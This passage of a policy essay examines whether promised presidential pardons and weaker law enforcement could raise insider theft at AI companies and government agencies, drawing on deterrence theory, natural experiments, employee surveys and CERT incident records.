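Presidents have reason to wait before pardoning someone, because a late pardon does them less political damage and preserves their leverage. It can also cover more conduct, since a pardon applies only to crimes that the recipient has already completed. Trump issued about 200 of his 238 first-term clemency grants in his final weeks in office.

Waiting makes the promise less valuable to the insider because the president may die, leave office early or lose interest. If an insider thinks there is an 80% chance that the president will still be in office at the end of the term, and a 50% chance that the president will then keep the promise, the insider's estimated chance of a pardon is 40%. That is still above the 25% break-even point in the example.

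The delay may also affect when insiders act. Someone who only partly trusts the president's promise of a pardon has most reason to wait until the last months, when there is less time for something to prevent it. Many political appointees are also about to leave by then, so the threat of dismissal deters them less. An agency might therefore want tighter limits on bulk copying near the end of an administration.

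A pardon may not fully protect an insider who steals data, because the crime may continue after the pardon is granted. A January pardon could cover copying a database in December but not selling the copy in March. The protection is therefore more useful to an insider who is rewarded quickly than to one who plans to exploit the data for years.

### Impunity can change who takes the job

Over several years, the promise of impunity could also change who works there. Nixon mentions that when an objector resigns, the president can give the task to "someone with fewer qualms". People who dislike what they see may leave, and people who want to exploit the access may apply.

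Even moderate turnover can greatly increase insider risk. Suppose five people in an office of 100 would misuse data if they stood to gain. If 20 of the others leave and half of their replacements would also misuse data, the number of risky employees rises from five to 15, even though nobody who stayed has become less honest.

This effect could also outlast the promise of pardons. If a new president announced an end to pardons for insiders, the expected sanction would rise at once, but replacing the people who joined under the earlier promise would take longer, especially if nobody knows who they are. The size of the effect is uncertain, and it is probably smaller at AI companies, where most people apply for the research or the salary.

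### Objections to the model

Most people do not calculate like this, and they often misjudge the risks. Becker anticipated part of this objection and did not assume "perfect knowledge" or "lightning-fast calculation". The chances in the formula are the insider's own estimates, however mistaken. If our researcher thinks there is only a 10% chance of detection, their expected loss is just $500,000 and they will steal the files with or without a pardon. Pardons also do not influence someone who has never thought about them. The promise matters to people who expect a serious risk of detection and have some reason to think the president would help.

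The formula also treats a 40% chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $2 million, though Becker allowed for people who like or dislike risk. People with judicial experience commonly believed that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, and Becker showed that, in his model, this means offenders like taking risks. If insiders are similar, a likely pardon should weaken deterrence more than a shorter sentence that reduces the expected punishment equally, because the pardon lowers the chance of being punished. But a salaried engineer with a mortgage may dislike risk, in which case even a small remaining chance of prison would deter them more than the formula suggests. Natural experiments are a better guide than theory to how strongly people respond.

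A president may also break a promise of a pardon. Trump considered pardoning White House officials after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 but did not, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that To Vima republished as *Trump Promises Mass Pardons to Staff Before Leaving Office*. He later told advisers that he should have. He had also mused about pardoning immigration officials if they had border agents physically turn migrants away, but former officials said they did not take the offer seriously. In November 2026 he said he would issue preemptive pardons to his administration "if I needed to", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says He’ll Use Preemptive Pardons* (2026). A sensible official would heavily discount such promises. But the example's break-even point is 25%, so even a promise that the president would probably break could be enough to change the official's choice.

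The objection I find most persuasive is that most employees would not steal the files even if they were sure to get away with it. Nixon argues that most government staff try to behave properly whatever the penalties. In the formula, this reluctance is the moral cost, which applies even if nobody detects the theft. Even with a guaranteed pardon, our researcher would refuse if the theft bothered them as much as losing $1.5 million. Surveys and experiments can give some idea of how common such people are. A pardon does not directly reduce their reluctance, although seeing colleagues go unpunished might eventually make misuse seem more normal.

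Even if norms restrain nearly everyone, the risk can still be serious because a single insider can be enough to steal the weights. Suppose 1% of employees would steal them if they didn't fear punishment. If a company lets 100 employees copy the weights, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them would do so. With 20 employees, the chance is 18%.

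## Natural experiments in which punishment became weaker or less likely

Becker's model predicts that more insiders will offend if they expect a pardon, but not how many more. Researchers can't measure the increase by pardoning engineers at random, but they can sometimes use a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes conditions for some people and not for comparable others. Three such experiments involve Italian prisoners who were released early, white-collar crime in the United States after the 9/11 attacks, and diplomats who parked illegally in New York. In each case, people broke the rules more when punishment was weaker or less likely, but the size of the response differed enormously.

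### Italy's clemency came with a threat

At the end of the 1990s, Italy's prisons held about 131 people for every 100 places. After years of debate, parliament passed a collective clemency law in July 2006 that cut three years from the sentences of most people who had committed their crimes before 2 May that year. Exceptions included mafia crimes, terrorism and kidnapping. The prison population fell from 60,710 to 38,847 overnight.

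The law also required anyone who committed another crime within five years, and received more than two years for it, to serve the cancelled time on top of the new sentence. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, used this rule to measure how people respond to a longer expected sentence. Among people with the same original sentence, the unserved part depended only on when they had entered prison, which is close to random. For example, two people with the same original sentence who entered prison a year apart might both have left on 1 August, the first with one year unserved and the second with two. If each then committed a robbery that carried ten years, the first would face 11 years and the second 12.

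The study followed 20,950 people for seven months, during which 11.5% returned to prison on a new charge. Among people with similar original sentences, the rate was 12.9% for those with less unserved time (8.5 months on average) and 10.2% for those with more (19.7 months). A regression using each person's exact unserved time gave a more conservative estimate that each additional month of expected sentence lowered the reoffending rate by 0.16 percentage points.

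Drago and colleagues also express this as an elasticity of −0.74, meaning that a 1% longer expected sentence reduces reoffending over seven months by about 0.74%. They took the expected sentence for a new crime to be 53.5 months, the sum of the average original sentence (39 months) and the average unserved time (14.5 months). One extra month lengthens that sentence by about 1.9%, and the 0.16-point drop in reoffending is about 1.4% of the 11.5% reoffending rate. Dividing the drop by the increase gives 0.74. Over a full year, they put the elasticity between −0.43 and −0.47, because more people reoffend in a year and the same 0.16 points is a smaller share of them.

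Each extra month of threatened punishment also meant one month less spent in prison, and the study cannot separate the two effects. The elasticity of −0.74 assumes that time already served makes no difference. Research from the US state of Georgia suggests that serving longer makes people less likely to reoffend. If that was also true in Italy, the shorter stays increased reoffending, and −0.74 understates how much the threat deterred people.

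People with original sentences longer than 69 months, who had generally committed more serious crimes, showed no clear response to the extra threat.

The study measures how sensitive people are to the length of a sentence, not the effect of a pardon. Everyone in the sample received clemency and still faced the ordinary punishment for a new crime plus some extra, so no group expected to escape punishment. After an ordinary presidential pardon, an insider who steals again normally faces only the punishment for the second theft, because the first sentence does not come back.

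Italy's parliament also chose a cut-off date earlier than the law's passage, so that nobody could commit a crime in July in the hope of clemency in August. An insider who trusts a president's promise of clemency, by contrast, can commit a crime expecting to be pardoned.

The Italian law also changed the severity of the punishment but not the chance of receiving it. If insiders respond more to the chance than to the severity, a likely pardon would have a larger effect than an estimate based on the Italian elasticity.

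### The FBI after 9/11

The second case is closer to what happens when investigators move to other work. After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI transferred agents from ordinary crime to terrorism, formally at first and then in larger numbers as new leads came in. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Reprioritization Efforts* (2005) compared the fiscal years before and after the change:

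| | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working on financial crime | 1,641 | 1,335 | −19% |
| Financial crime cases opened | 17,402 | 10,463 | −40% |
| Agents working on frauds against financial institutions under $100,000 | 111 | 20 | −82% |
| All criminal matters referred to federal prosecutors | 22,876 | 16,725 | −27% |

These totals show that enforcement fell, but not whether crime rose as a result. Nguyen (2021) answered that question in *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement* by comparing different parts of the country. FBI field offices responded differently. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the Miami office kept about the same number of financial crime squads, while Phoenix cut back from five white-collar squads.

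The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fraud rose by 30% in areas where the FBI moved many agents away from white-collar crime and by 10% where it moved few. The 10% would reflect nationwide factors such as the economy, so researchers would attribute the other 20 percentage points to the loss of agents.

A simple comparison could still be misleading if offices moved agents because they had little fraud to investigate. Nguyen therefore also used the size of the local Muslim population, which affected how far the FBI shifted an office towards counterterrorism but presumably had little direct connection with fraud.

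Offices that shifted further towards counterterrorism had a larger fall in white-collar cases referred to prosecutors. The areas they covered also had larger increases in wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions. Weaker enforcement usually uncovers fewer crimes, so undercounting would tend to hide an increase like this rather than create one.

Illegal insider trading is the most relevant of these offences because it often involves employees who have a legitimate reason to know something confidential and use it for a forbidden purpose. An engineer who sells a training method does the same. In *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance*, Nguyen and Quoc Nguyen found a similar pattern after the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the US stock market, closed regional offices. Insider trading rose at companies near those offices compared with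 similar companies elsewhere.

Some of the increase after 9/11 may not be due to weaker deterrence. Fraudsters the FBI fails to catch can keep committing fraud, so crime could rise even if nobody new was tempted. Such repeat offending matters less for the theft of model weights, where a single success may be enough. Areas with large Muslim populations may also differ from others in ways that affected white-collar crime after 2001, and difference-in-differences removes only differences that stay constant over time.

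Other evidence on the period is mixed. GAO, Congress's audit office, found the data inconclusive on how the FBI's new priorities had affected federal efforts against drug, white-collar and violent crime. In the inspector general's survey of state and local police, 61% said the FBI's shift had no effect on their white-collar investigations, and only 9% said it had a negative effect. But in interviews, local officials described financial crime as the main area they could not handle alone, and some said the cases were beyond their expertise or legal authority. Many police forces would probably also lack the expertise or authority to investigate the theft of a language model.

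The FBI mainly gave up small cases. It assigned more agents to corporate fraud, its top financial-crime priority, in 2004 than in 2000. The theft of a leading AI company's model weights would presumably be treated as a major case and keep some priority even at an overstretched agency. An official's misuse of a few hundred personal records is more like the small bank frauds that go uninvestigated.

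### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Unlike the prisoners and fraudsters, foreign diplomats at the United Nations in New York had a guarantee against punishment, at least for parking violations. Police could ticket a diplomat's car, but until late 2002 the city could not make the diplomat pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million in fines.

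Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used these tickets to study how officials from 149 countries behave when the law cannot be enforced against them. The diplomats all faced the same lack of enforcement, and they had similar parking problems because most missions are within a mile of the UN. If punishment were the only thing restraining people, they should all have parked illegally whenever it suited them.

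The number of unpaid tickets varied widely by the diplomats' home country. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 each per year and Egypt's 141, while the averages for 22 countries, including Norway, Japan and Canada, round to zero. Diplomats from countries with a worse reputation for corruption generally had more tickets, although there were many exceptions, including Kuwait, whose corruption score was better than average. Moving from Nigeria's score to Norway's is associated with about 80% fewer tickets.

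National income does not explain the pattern. Neither do the demands of the job, because the pattern also appears in tickets issued between 10pm and 6am, more than five blocks from the UN. Diplomats may have worried about trouble at home, although Fisman and Miguel found very little press coverage of individual offenders and no sign that countries recalled diplomats early for collecting tickets.

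The diplomats' violations also increased the longer they stayed in New York. The increase was proportionally fastest among diplomats from less corrupt countries, who had started from a much lower level. Fisman and Miguel describe the average increase as 8.4% for each additional month, but their regression uses the logarithm of time, which implies a slower increase of about 6% each time the length of stay doubles. Either way, the increase supports the worry that working where nobody faces punishment gradually weakens people's reluctance to break rules.

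In October 2002, the US State Department let New York City remove the diplomatic licence plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The city had already penalised 30 countries as a warning to others. Unpaid violations fell by about 98%. When Fisman and Miguel included paid tickets, the estimated fall was still over 96%, so the drop was not mainly due to diplomats paying their fines.

The new rule applied to all the diplomats at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Violations had also dropped after 9/11, for reasons unrelated to licence plates. But the second fall was so large and sudden that it would be hard to explain without the new rule. The punishment was mild, which suggests that a small penalty can work very well if people are confident it will be imposed.

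### Politicians who lost their immunity

A study of corruption among politicians would come closer to the case of a protected official. Comparisons between countries are a weak guide, because countries choose their own immunity laws, and those with strong protection may differ in many other ways. *Deterrence and Compellence in Parliament* (2023) offers a better comparison within Turkey's parliament, where a constitutional amendment removed immunity from prosecution for 132 of the 550 members.

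After losing immunity, those members gave fewer and shorter speeches, interrupted colleagues less and voted against the government less often, according to *Deterrence and Compellence in the Parliament*, an earlier version of the study. There was no evidence that the government had picked out the most outspoken opponents, which makes it more likely that the loss of immunity caused the change.

The study shows that fear of prosecution can suppress lawful behaviour, including opposition to the government. This somewhat supports the argument that a pardon might reassure officials who fear prosecution for doing their jobs. It also counts against trying to reduce insider risk by making officials more afraid of prosecution in general. The study does not measure corruption, so it can't establish whether immunity encourages theft.

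### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The United States is going through another large shift in law enforcement, and this time agents have moved to immigration. Experts told The Marshall Project (2025) that federal agencies had not changed their priorities so completely since 9/11.

Estimates of the size of the move depend on who is counted. *A quarter of FBI agents are assigned to immigration enforcement*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald from October 2025, used FBI data showing that about 3,000 of the bureau's roughly 13,000 agents were working on immigration. In the largest field offices, the share was over 40%. The Intercept (2026) later obtained records with higher numbers. The New Republic's summary of those records reported an increase from 279 agents before January 2025 to more than 6,500 by September, but it is unclear from the records whether the count includes other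 staff. The Intercept also cited a disclosure from the immigration agency, ICE, that gave the number as 2,840 of 13,700 special agents, or one in five.

In a January 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office, Democratic members of Congress stated that the administration had diverted more than 25,000 federal law enforcement personnel, many of whom had worked on white-collar crime, to immigration. This is the broadest figure, covering several agencies, but it comes from political opponents of the president.

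The Justice Department also dropped 23,000 criminal investigations in the first six months of Trump's second term, according to *Trump’s Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration* (Morales and Armstrong, 2026). It dropped nearly 11,000 of them in February 2025 alone. The previous monthly record, going back to at least 2004, was just over 6,500. During the same six months, the department prosecuted 32,000 new immigration cases.

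White-collar prosecutions, however, had been falling for much longer. TRAC's *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025), based on Justice Department records, counts 10,162 in the 2011 fiscal year and 4,332 in 2024, a decline that continued under presidents of both parties. TRAC projected 3,862 for 2025 based on the six months to March, but more than half of that period fell before Trump took office, so the projection is not a good measure of the new administration's policies. In those six months, prosecutors filed charges in 24% of the white-collar cases that investigators sent them, down from between 30% and 50% in earlier years.

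Prison sentences were often short even before the recent changes. According to TRAC, the median prison term for white-collar crime from 1986 to 2024 was six months, and the average was 19 months. Linwei Ding's sentence of just under a year for stealing Google's trade secrets was therefore not unusually lenient.

*Trends in White-Collar Crime 2025* (Hinton and Huffman, 2026) gives a narrower count for the whole of 2025. The Justice Department's Fraud Section and the federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought 51 financial fraud cases that year, compared with a ten-year average of 73. Hinton and Huffman warn that such counts measure what prosecutors do, not how much fraud there is. The department has also increased its work on healthcare fraud, which the count excludes.

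In *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms*, Bantz (2026) reports that the Justice Department denies that helping with immigration has harmed its work on white-collar crime. But defence lawyers told Bantz that investigations of some of their clients had stalled, in some cases because the lead investigators had left. A campaigner for financial transparency thought that diverting agents and pardoning white-collar offenders together gave an impression of near "impunity".

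For AI companies, the most worrying change may be in counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies. Lucas (2026), in *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind*, reports that the focus on immigration and violent crime has left counterintelligence understaffed. In the period Nguyen studied, by contrast, the FBI made it one of its top two priorities. An engineer working for a foreign government might be less likely to be caught today than in 2004, when the FBI was expanding its efforts to catch spies.

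None of these figures measures thefts by insiders at AI companies. Prosecutors also won a conviction against Ding at trial in January 2026, during the shift. If the pattern after 9/11 repeats, white-collar crime should have risen most where FBI offices moved the most agents, but it is too early for a comparable study.

### How similar these people are to AI company insiders

The Italian prisoners are the least like AI engineers. Fewer than 1% had a college degree, and only about a third had a permanent job before prison. An engineer has more to lose from a conviction and has usually never committed a crime. Drago and colleagues doubt whether their results apply to people who have never been to prison. But they found that groups with very different rates of reoffending were similarly sensitive to the threat of punishment, so the response may not be limited to habitual criminals.

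White-collar offenders are much closer to insiders in education, occupation and what they stand to lose. But after 9/11 the risk of punishment fell somewhat for everyone, while a promised pardon could remove most of the risk for one person. White-collar crime increased even though few fraudsters could have known how many agents their local FBI office had reassigned. An insider would be much more likely to notice a promise made directly to them.

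The diplomats' position most closely resembles that of a politically protected official. They were educated government employees who knew beforehand that the law would not punish them. But their immunity from parking fines was close to certain, whereas a president may not keep a promise of a pardon. Illegal parking is also a trivial offense, and many people who would park illegally would never steal a company's most valuable secret.

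The effects differ greatly in size. If the Italian estimate held all the way to zero punishment, reoffending would rise by about 74%, although no one in that study came near zero. The diplomats had around 50 times as many unpaid violations without enforcement as with it. Suppose a company normally has a 0.1% chance each year that an insider steals its weights. If nobody feared prison, that chance would rise to about 0.17% based on the Italian figure, or about 5% based on the diplomats' figure.

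The lower figure is probably the better guide for model weights. Stealing them takes planning and usually a buyer, most engineers would regard it as seriously wrong, and the thief would still face dismissal and a lawsuit. The diplomats faced hardly any such obstacles, so their behavior depended almost entirely on enforcement.

Misuse of personal records can be much more like illegal parking. Looking up a neighbour's tax file takes a few seconds, requires no accomplice and may seem harmless to the person doing it. An official can also do it again the next day, and become bolder each time nothing happens. If an agency's staff stop expecting punishment, such misuse is likely to increase sooner and by more than the theft of entire databases. The increase may also be easier to reverse. The diplomats changed their behaviour almost as soon as the city started taking licence plates, so an agency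 might prevent much of this misuse by promptly suspending the accounts of people who look up records without a reason, even without prosecutions.

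## Surveys and experiments on employees

An agency can suspend an official's account without help from a prosecutor. Information-security researchers have spent over 20 years studying whether employers' own penalties, such as reprimands and dismissal, make staff follow the rules. They generally find that punishment helps, but employees' sense of right and wrong matters more.

*Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls on Employee Information Security*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, is the most recent large review, a meta-analysis that combines the results of 183 earlier studies. It compares formal controls, such as official rules and penalties, with informal ones, meaning colleagues' shared norms and people's own standards. Informal controls generally did more to make employees follow security rules, and their effect varied less between settings. If the same is true of serious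 theft, a pardon would leave the stronger, informal controls in place.

But Liu and colleagues also found that formal controls work partly by strengthening informal ones. Employees learn from official rules what their colleagues expect, and may come to expect it of themselves. An organisation that visibly stops punishing misuse could therefore weaken its norms too, though probably not at once. This is consistent with the behaviour of the diplomats in New York, who collected more parking tickets the longer they stayed.

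### How the studies work

Researchers usually survey employees about the rules and penalties at their own workplace. In fewer studies, employees read a short story about someone breaking a rule and say whether they would do the same. In one story from *Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010), a manager called Pekka wants to analyse his company's customer database on a business trip. The database includes credit card numbers, and the company forbids copying it to an unencrypted USB drive. Pekka knows that a colleague recently got a reprimand for doing this, but he copies the database anyway.

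Employees then rated the chance that they would do what Pekka did. They also rated how likely they would be to get a formal sanction if management found out, and how much of a problem the sanction would cause them. Researchers can use these ratings to check whether people who expect worse punishment are less willing to break the rule.

"Certainty" means different things in different surveys. Siponen and Vance's final questions concern the chance of punishment once management knows, while those in many other surveys concern the chance of getting caught. A pardon changes only what happens after someone gets caught, so a strong result for detection is weak evidence of what a pardon would do.

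D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. Security policies, training and computer monitoring appeared to deter misuse when employees knew about them, because they made punishment seem more likely or more severe. Perceived severity reduced the intention to misuse computers more than perceived certainty did, and the effect of both depended on how moral the person was.

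### How much punishment matters

*Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017), a meta-analysis of 25 studies, compared punishment with other influences on whether employees follow security policies. The table shows some of the results, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

| Influence | Strength of the link with following the rules |
|---|---|
| Attitude towards following the policy | 0.57 |
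| Personal norms and ethics | 0.54 |
| What other people expect | 0.54 |
| Certainty of detection | 0.41 |
| Support from the organisation | 0.33 |
| Expecting punishment | 0.33 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.11 |
| Rewards | 0.05 |

The strongest influences, such as conscience, are the hardest for managers to change, whereas a company can install monitoring software in a few weeks.

The effect of severity of punishment looks very weak here, perhaps partly because Cram and colleagues left out studies of deliberate misuse. Their larger 2019 meta-analysis covered breaking the rules as well as following them. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, which lists 53 studies on deterrence at work, reports that the 2019 meta-analysis found effects between 0.30 and 0.50 for both certainty of detection and severity of punishment.

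Another 2019 meta-analysis looked only at deterrence and pooled 35 studies with about 10,500 responses. It found correlations of 0.33 for the certainty of formal punishment and 0.29 for its severity, which means they could account for about 11% and 8% of the differences between employees, respectively. The correlation for certainty was weaker in countries such as the United States and Germany (0.29) than in countries such as China and South Korea (0.56), where people more readily accept unequal power.

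The same analysis found that the severity of punishment was more strongly linked to behaviour when the rule-breaking was at least partly malicious (0.40) than when it was not (0.24). This suggests that surveys about minor lapses, such as forgotten passwords and untidy desks, underestimate how much thieves fear punishment. But only one of the 35 studies, on software piracy, clearly involved malicious behaviour. There is hardly any survey evidence on employees who would steal something as valuable as model weights.

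Researchers also disagree about whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters employees more. D'Arcy and colleagues found that severity did, but several other surveys found an effect only for certainty. Because these findings conflict, they don't show whether a likely pardon would weaken deterrence more than a shorter sentence would.

### Averages can hide the people who matter

Suppose 98 of a company's 100 employees would never steal its model weights, and the other two hold back only because they fear punishment. A survey of all 100 would show that punishment makes little difference on average, but those two would steal the weights if the threat of punishment were removed.

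Some studies suggest that employees differ in this way. In a 2010 survey by Li and colleagues, listed in *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, severe sanctions deterred only employees with very weak personal objections to misusing the internet, and made everyone else less willing to comply. Jaeger and colleagues (2021) similarly found that employees with a positive attitude to security rules followed them because of personal norms, whatever the punishment. Those who disliked the rules but followed them anyway responded to punishment, especially its severity.

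An expected pardon may therefore be dangerous even if the average effect is weak. But the weak effect suggests that threatening all staff with harsher penalties is a poor response, since this could annoy employees who already behave well.

*Going beyond deterrence (2022)* studied deliberate misuse of an employer's information, which is closer to insider theft. Employees misused information more if they stood to gain financially or felt that the employer had broken its promises to them. The study found no direct effect of the employer's deterrence. Its estimate for deterrence was 0.048, about a quarter of the 0.195 for self-control (these figures are on a different scale from the table's). Deterrence did change how strongly financial motives led to misuse, but not how strongly grievances did. A pardon may therefore matter more to someone who wants to sell files than to someone who wants revenge.

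Other surveys also suggest that fairness matters. Son (2011) found that neither the certainty nor the severity of punishment had a clear effect after accounting for whether employees considered the policy legitimate and shared the organisation's values. A survey by Posey and colleagues (2011) found that computer monitoring was associated with more computer abuse by insiders. An employer that responds to weaker prosecution with surveillance its staff consider unfair could therefore increase abuse.

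### Excuses

Employees who think a rule is right may still break it if they have a good enough excuse. Criminologists call this neutralisation. Siponen and Vance asked about six kinds of excuse, including that nobody gets hurt, that there was no real choice, and that good work makes up for an occasional violation.

All six excuses correlated more strongly with the intention to break rules than formal sanctions did. The correlation for formal sanctions was −0.28, meaning that people who expected them were somewhat less willing to break the rules. For excuses, it ranged from 0.34 for not knowing or understanding the policy to 0.66 for a "higher loyalty", such as getting the job done. Formal sanctions no longer had a significant effect once the statistical model included excuses.

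This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of excuses. Pekka copied the database to save his company time and money, so someone who says it is all right to break a security rule to get a job done has almost said that they would do the same. The answers also all came from the same questionnaire, although Siponen and Vance ran several statistical checks and did not think this had distorted the results.

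A promised pardon could give an official an excuse as well as protection. An official who copies a benefits database at the request of a president's aide can think of it as loyalty to an elected leader, and may take the offer of a pardon as a sign that the act is justified. Siponen and Vance originally asked about a similar excuse, whether it was all right to break a policy to complete a task set by management. They dropped the question for statistical reasons, so the 0.66 figure doesn't directly cover that excuse.

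### Experiments at real workplaces

Survey respondents who say what a fictional employee should do with a USB drive may behave differently when they have the drive themselves. Of the 53 studies in *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, 49 relied entirely on what employees reported about themselves. Field experiments are rarer but more informative, because they observe what employees do.

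*The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023) studied a workplace that introduced internet monitoring. Employees initially spent less time online for personal reasons, partly because they worried about sanctions. Four months later this reduction had disappeared, but employees were still doing less voluntary work to help the organisation.

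Punishing employees may change their behaviour for longer than warning them that someone is watching. Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) found that punishing employees for personal internet use changed the behaviour of both those punished and their colleagues, and the effect lasted until the data ended three months later. The study had no control group, so something else at the company could have caused the change.

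*A field experiment on ISP training designs for enhancing employee information security* (Nastjuk, Rampold and colleagues, 2025) found that employees learned more when security training included arguments about punishment and security threats, with benefits that lasted at least three weeks. *Changing information security behaviour*, which appears to be an earlier version, gives figures from a German energy trading company. After training that mentioned punishment, six of 31 employees clicked on a link in a fake phishing email, compared with ten of 25 after ordinary training. A difference this large could arise by chance about 9% of the time. The training also made no clear difference to whether employees locked their laptops or left confidential papers out, although they had said they intended to follow the rules.

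Clicking on a phishing link is a mistake, so this experiment shows at most that talk of punishment makes people more careful. It doesn't show that such talk would deter someone who plans to steal a database, because that person is already paying attention.

### Support instead of threats

If punishment becomes less reliable, an employer could try to give employees fewer reasons to harm it. Researchers at CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, call this positive deterrence. They have examined whether insider incidents are less common where employees feel that the organisation values them and cares about their wellbeing.

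The evidence that support from the organisation prevents insider incidents is fairly weak. In the table from Cram and colleagues, such support is linked to following security rules about as strongly (0.33) as expecting punishment is. But that figure seems to come from only four results, which differed considerably, and it concerns ordinary compliance rather than theft. Comparing supportive employers with others also can't show that support prevents incidents, because a well-run company may both treat its staff well and have better security, and a company that has just suffered a theft may become less pleasant to work for.

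Positive deterrence still seems worth trying at an AI company, because fair treatment has other benefits and does not depend on prosecutors. It would probably do most to prevent theft by employees with a grievance. It offers much less protection against someone who joined to steal, or an official who feels well supported by the political patron who wants the data.

### If the employer can still punish

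The survey questions are mostly about reprimands and other penalties at work, and a pardon doesn't stop an employer from imposing these. If the employer is still willing to impose them, most of the deterrence these studies measured should remain.

The threat of dismissal could be enough to prevent a lot of minor misuse. Suppose an official would pay $500 to see a neighbour's tax file, has a 5% chance of getting caught, and would lose $100,000 if dismissed. The expected loss is $5,000, so the official has good reason not to look even with no chance of prosecution. With a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected loss would still be $1,000.

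Dismissal deters people much less when the asset they could steal is very valuable. In the earlier worked example, the researcher who was certain to be pardoned could sell files for $2 million and expected to lose only $500,000 by doing so. An employer can't make up the difference by being stricter about dismissal.

The surveys provide little evidence about such thefts because researchers choose familiar situations. Siponen and Vance based their stories on common problems reported by 54 security specialists in Finland, who most often mentioned employees failing to lock or log out of their computers. This makes the answers more realistic but the method poorly suited to rare and serious crimes.

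### If nobody can dismiss the insider

Political protection can also keep an insider from being dismissed. An agency head may refuse to discipline an official whom the president favours, and a company that depends on government contracts may hesitate to dismiss an employee with powerful friends. The official in the tax file example would then face no risk of dismissal, however good the agency's monitoring was.

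Disapproval from other people might still restrain the official, but perhaps less than the surveys imply. Siponen and Vance count losing the respect of co-workers, losing the respect of a manager and harming one's chances of promotion among informal sanctions. But an insider whose patron controls the agency could gain a manager's respect and a better chance of promotion by misusing data on the patron's behalf. The remaining restraints would be the insider's own conscience and the opinion of co-workers, who may be afraid to object.

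If punishing one employee discourages others, as Hensel and Kacprzak's results suggest, leaving a known offender in place could also encourage colleagues to offend, including those whom nobody has promised a pardon. An agency that can't dismiss the offender may still be able to limit this effect by removing the offender's access to the data, if the person who controls the accounts doesn't answer to the same patron.

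## Records of insiders who were caught

Few people who answer surveys about workplace rules have stolen anything valuable. Records of insiders caught by an employer or the police describe cases closer to the thefts that matter for AI companies. They can show how insiders steal, why, and which warning signs their colleagues missed. But they can't show how many other employees considered stealing and decided against it, so they are poor evidence of how well deterrence works.

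### CERT's collection of incidents

CERT, the Carnegie Mellon centre that also studies positive deterrence, has collected insider incidents since the early 2000s, at first with the US Secret Service. *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak, 2012) drew on more than 700 of them, and the collection has grown since. Most of the information comes from court documents and press reports, with some from interviews. An incident therefore usually enters the collection only if the employer noticed it, reported it, and found a prosecutor willing to take the case.

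The deliberate incidents mostly fall into three types, which differ in who commits them and when.

| Type | Typical insider | Usual motive | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of intellectual property | Engineers, scientists, programmers and sales staff, taking files they were allowed to open | A new job, their own business or a foreign organisation | Around the time they resign |
| Sabotage of computer systems | System administrators and other technical staff | Revenge | After a dispute or dismissal |
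| Fraud | Staff who handle records or payments | Money | Over months or years in the job |

The first type is the most relevant to AI companies. Many of these thieves took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving, so CERT recommends checking what departing employees have recently copied. Anthony Levandowski, the self-driving car engineer whom President Trump later pardoned, admitted taking a file from Google shortly before resigning. The check costs little and doesn't require a prosecutor, but it comes too late to stop anyone who copied the files a year earlier.

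CERT's researchers also describe two kinds of intellectual property thief. The "entitled independent" takes work that they helped create and feel they own. The "ambitious leader" has a larger plan, often to start a business or supply a foreign organisation, and may recruit colleagues. The threat of prosecution probably deters entitled independents less than its severity would suggest, because people who think the files are theirs may not see taking them as a crime.

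In *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) studied 49 insider incidents from 1996 to 2002. Revenge was a motive in 84% of them, and 80% of the insiders had already behaved in ways that worried people at work. More than half had left the organisation before the attack, which suggests that promptly closing accounts would have prevented some of the damage.

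Colleagues and customers often matter more to detection than security staff do. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (Randazzo, Keeney et al., 2004) examined 23 incidents at banks and other financial firms. People without security jobs detected 61% of them, and in 85% somebody besides the insider knew at least something about the plan or the act. The sample is small, but the findings support protecting witnesses who come forward. An insider who expects a pardon still has to worry about a colleague telling the employer, unless the employer is also on the insider's side.

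Detection can still take years. A later CERT study of fraud in financial services (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) found that frauds went undiscovered for an average of 32 months. An official who looks up personal records for money could probably go undetected for a similar time, since each search resembles ordinary work.

### Americans who spied

The US Defense Department's personnel security researchers have kept a separate set of records on Americans involved in espionage. The 2017 edition, Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, covers 209 people. It relies on public information, such as court records and news reports, and includes some people who escaped or died before a trial. It omits unidentified spies and cases that remain classified.

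Money was a prominent motive in the Cold War cases of the 1980s, while people who began spying after 1990 more often had divided loyalties, meaning an attachment to another country or cause. Herbig's 2008 edition found that two thirds of the spies since 1990 had volunteered rather than been recruited, and that 80% had received no payment. Some of the unpaid spies wanted money but approached an undercover agent or were caught before a sale, so fewer than 80% were uninterested in money.

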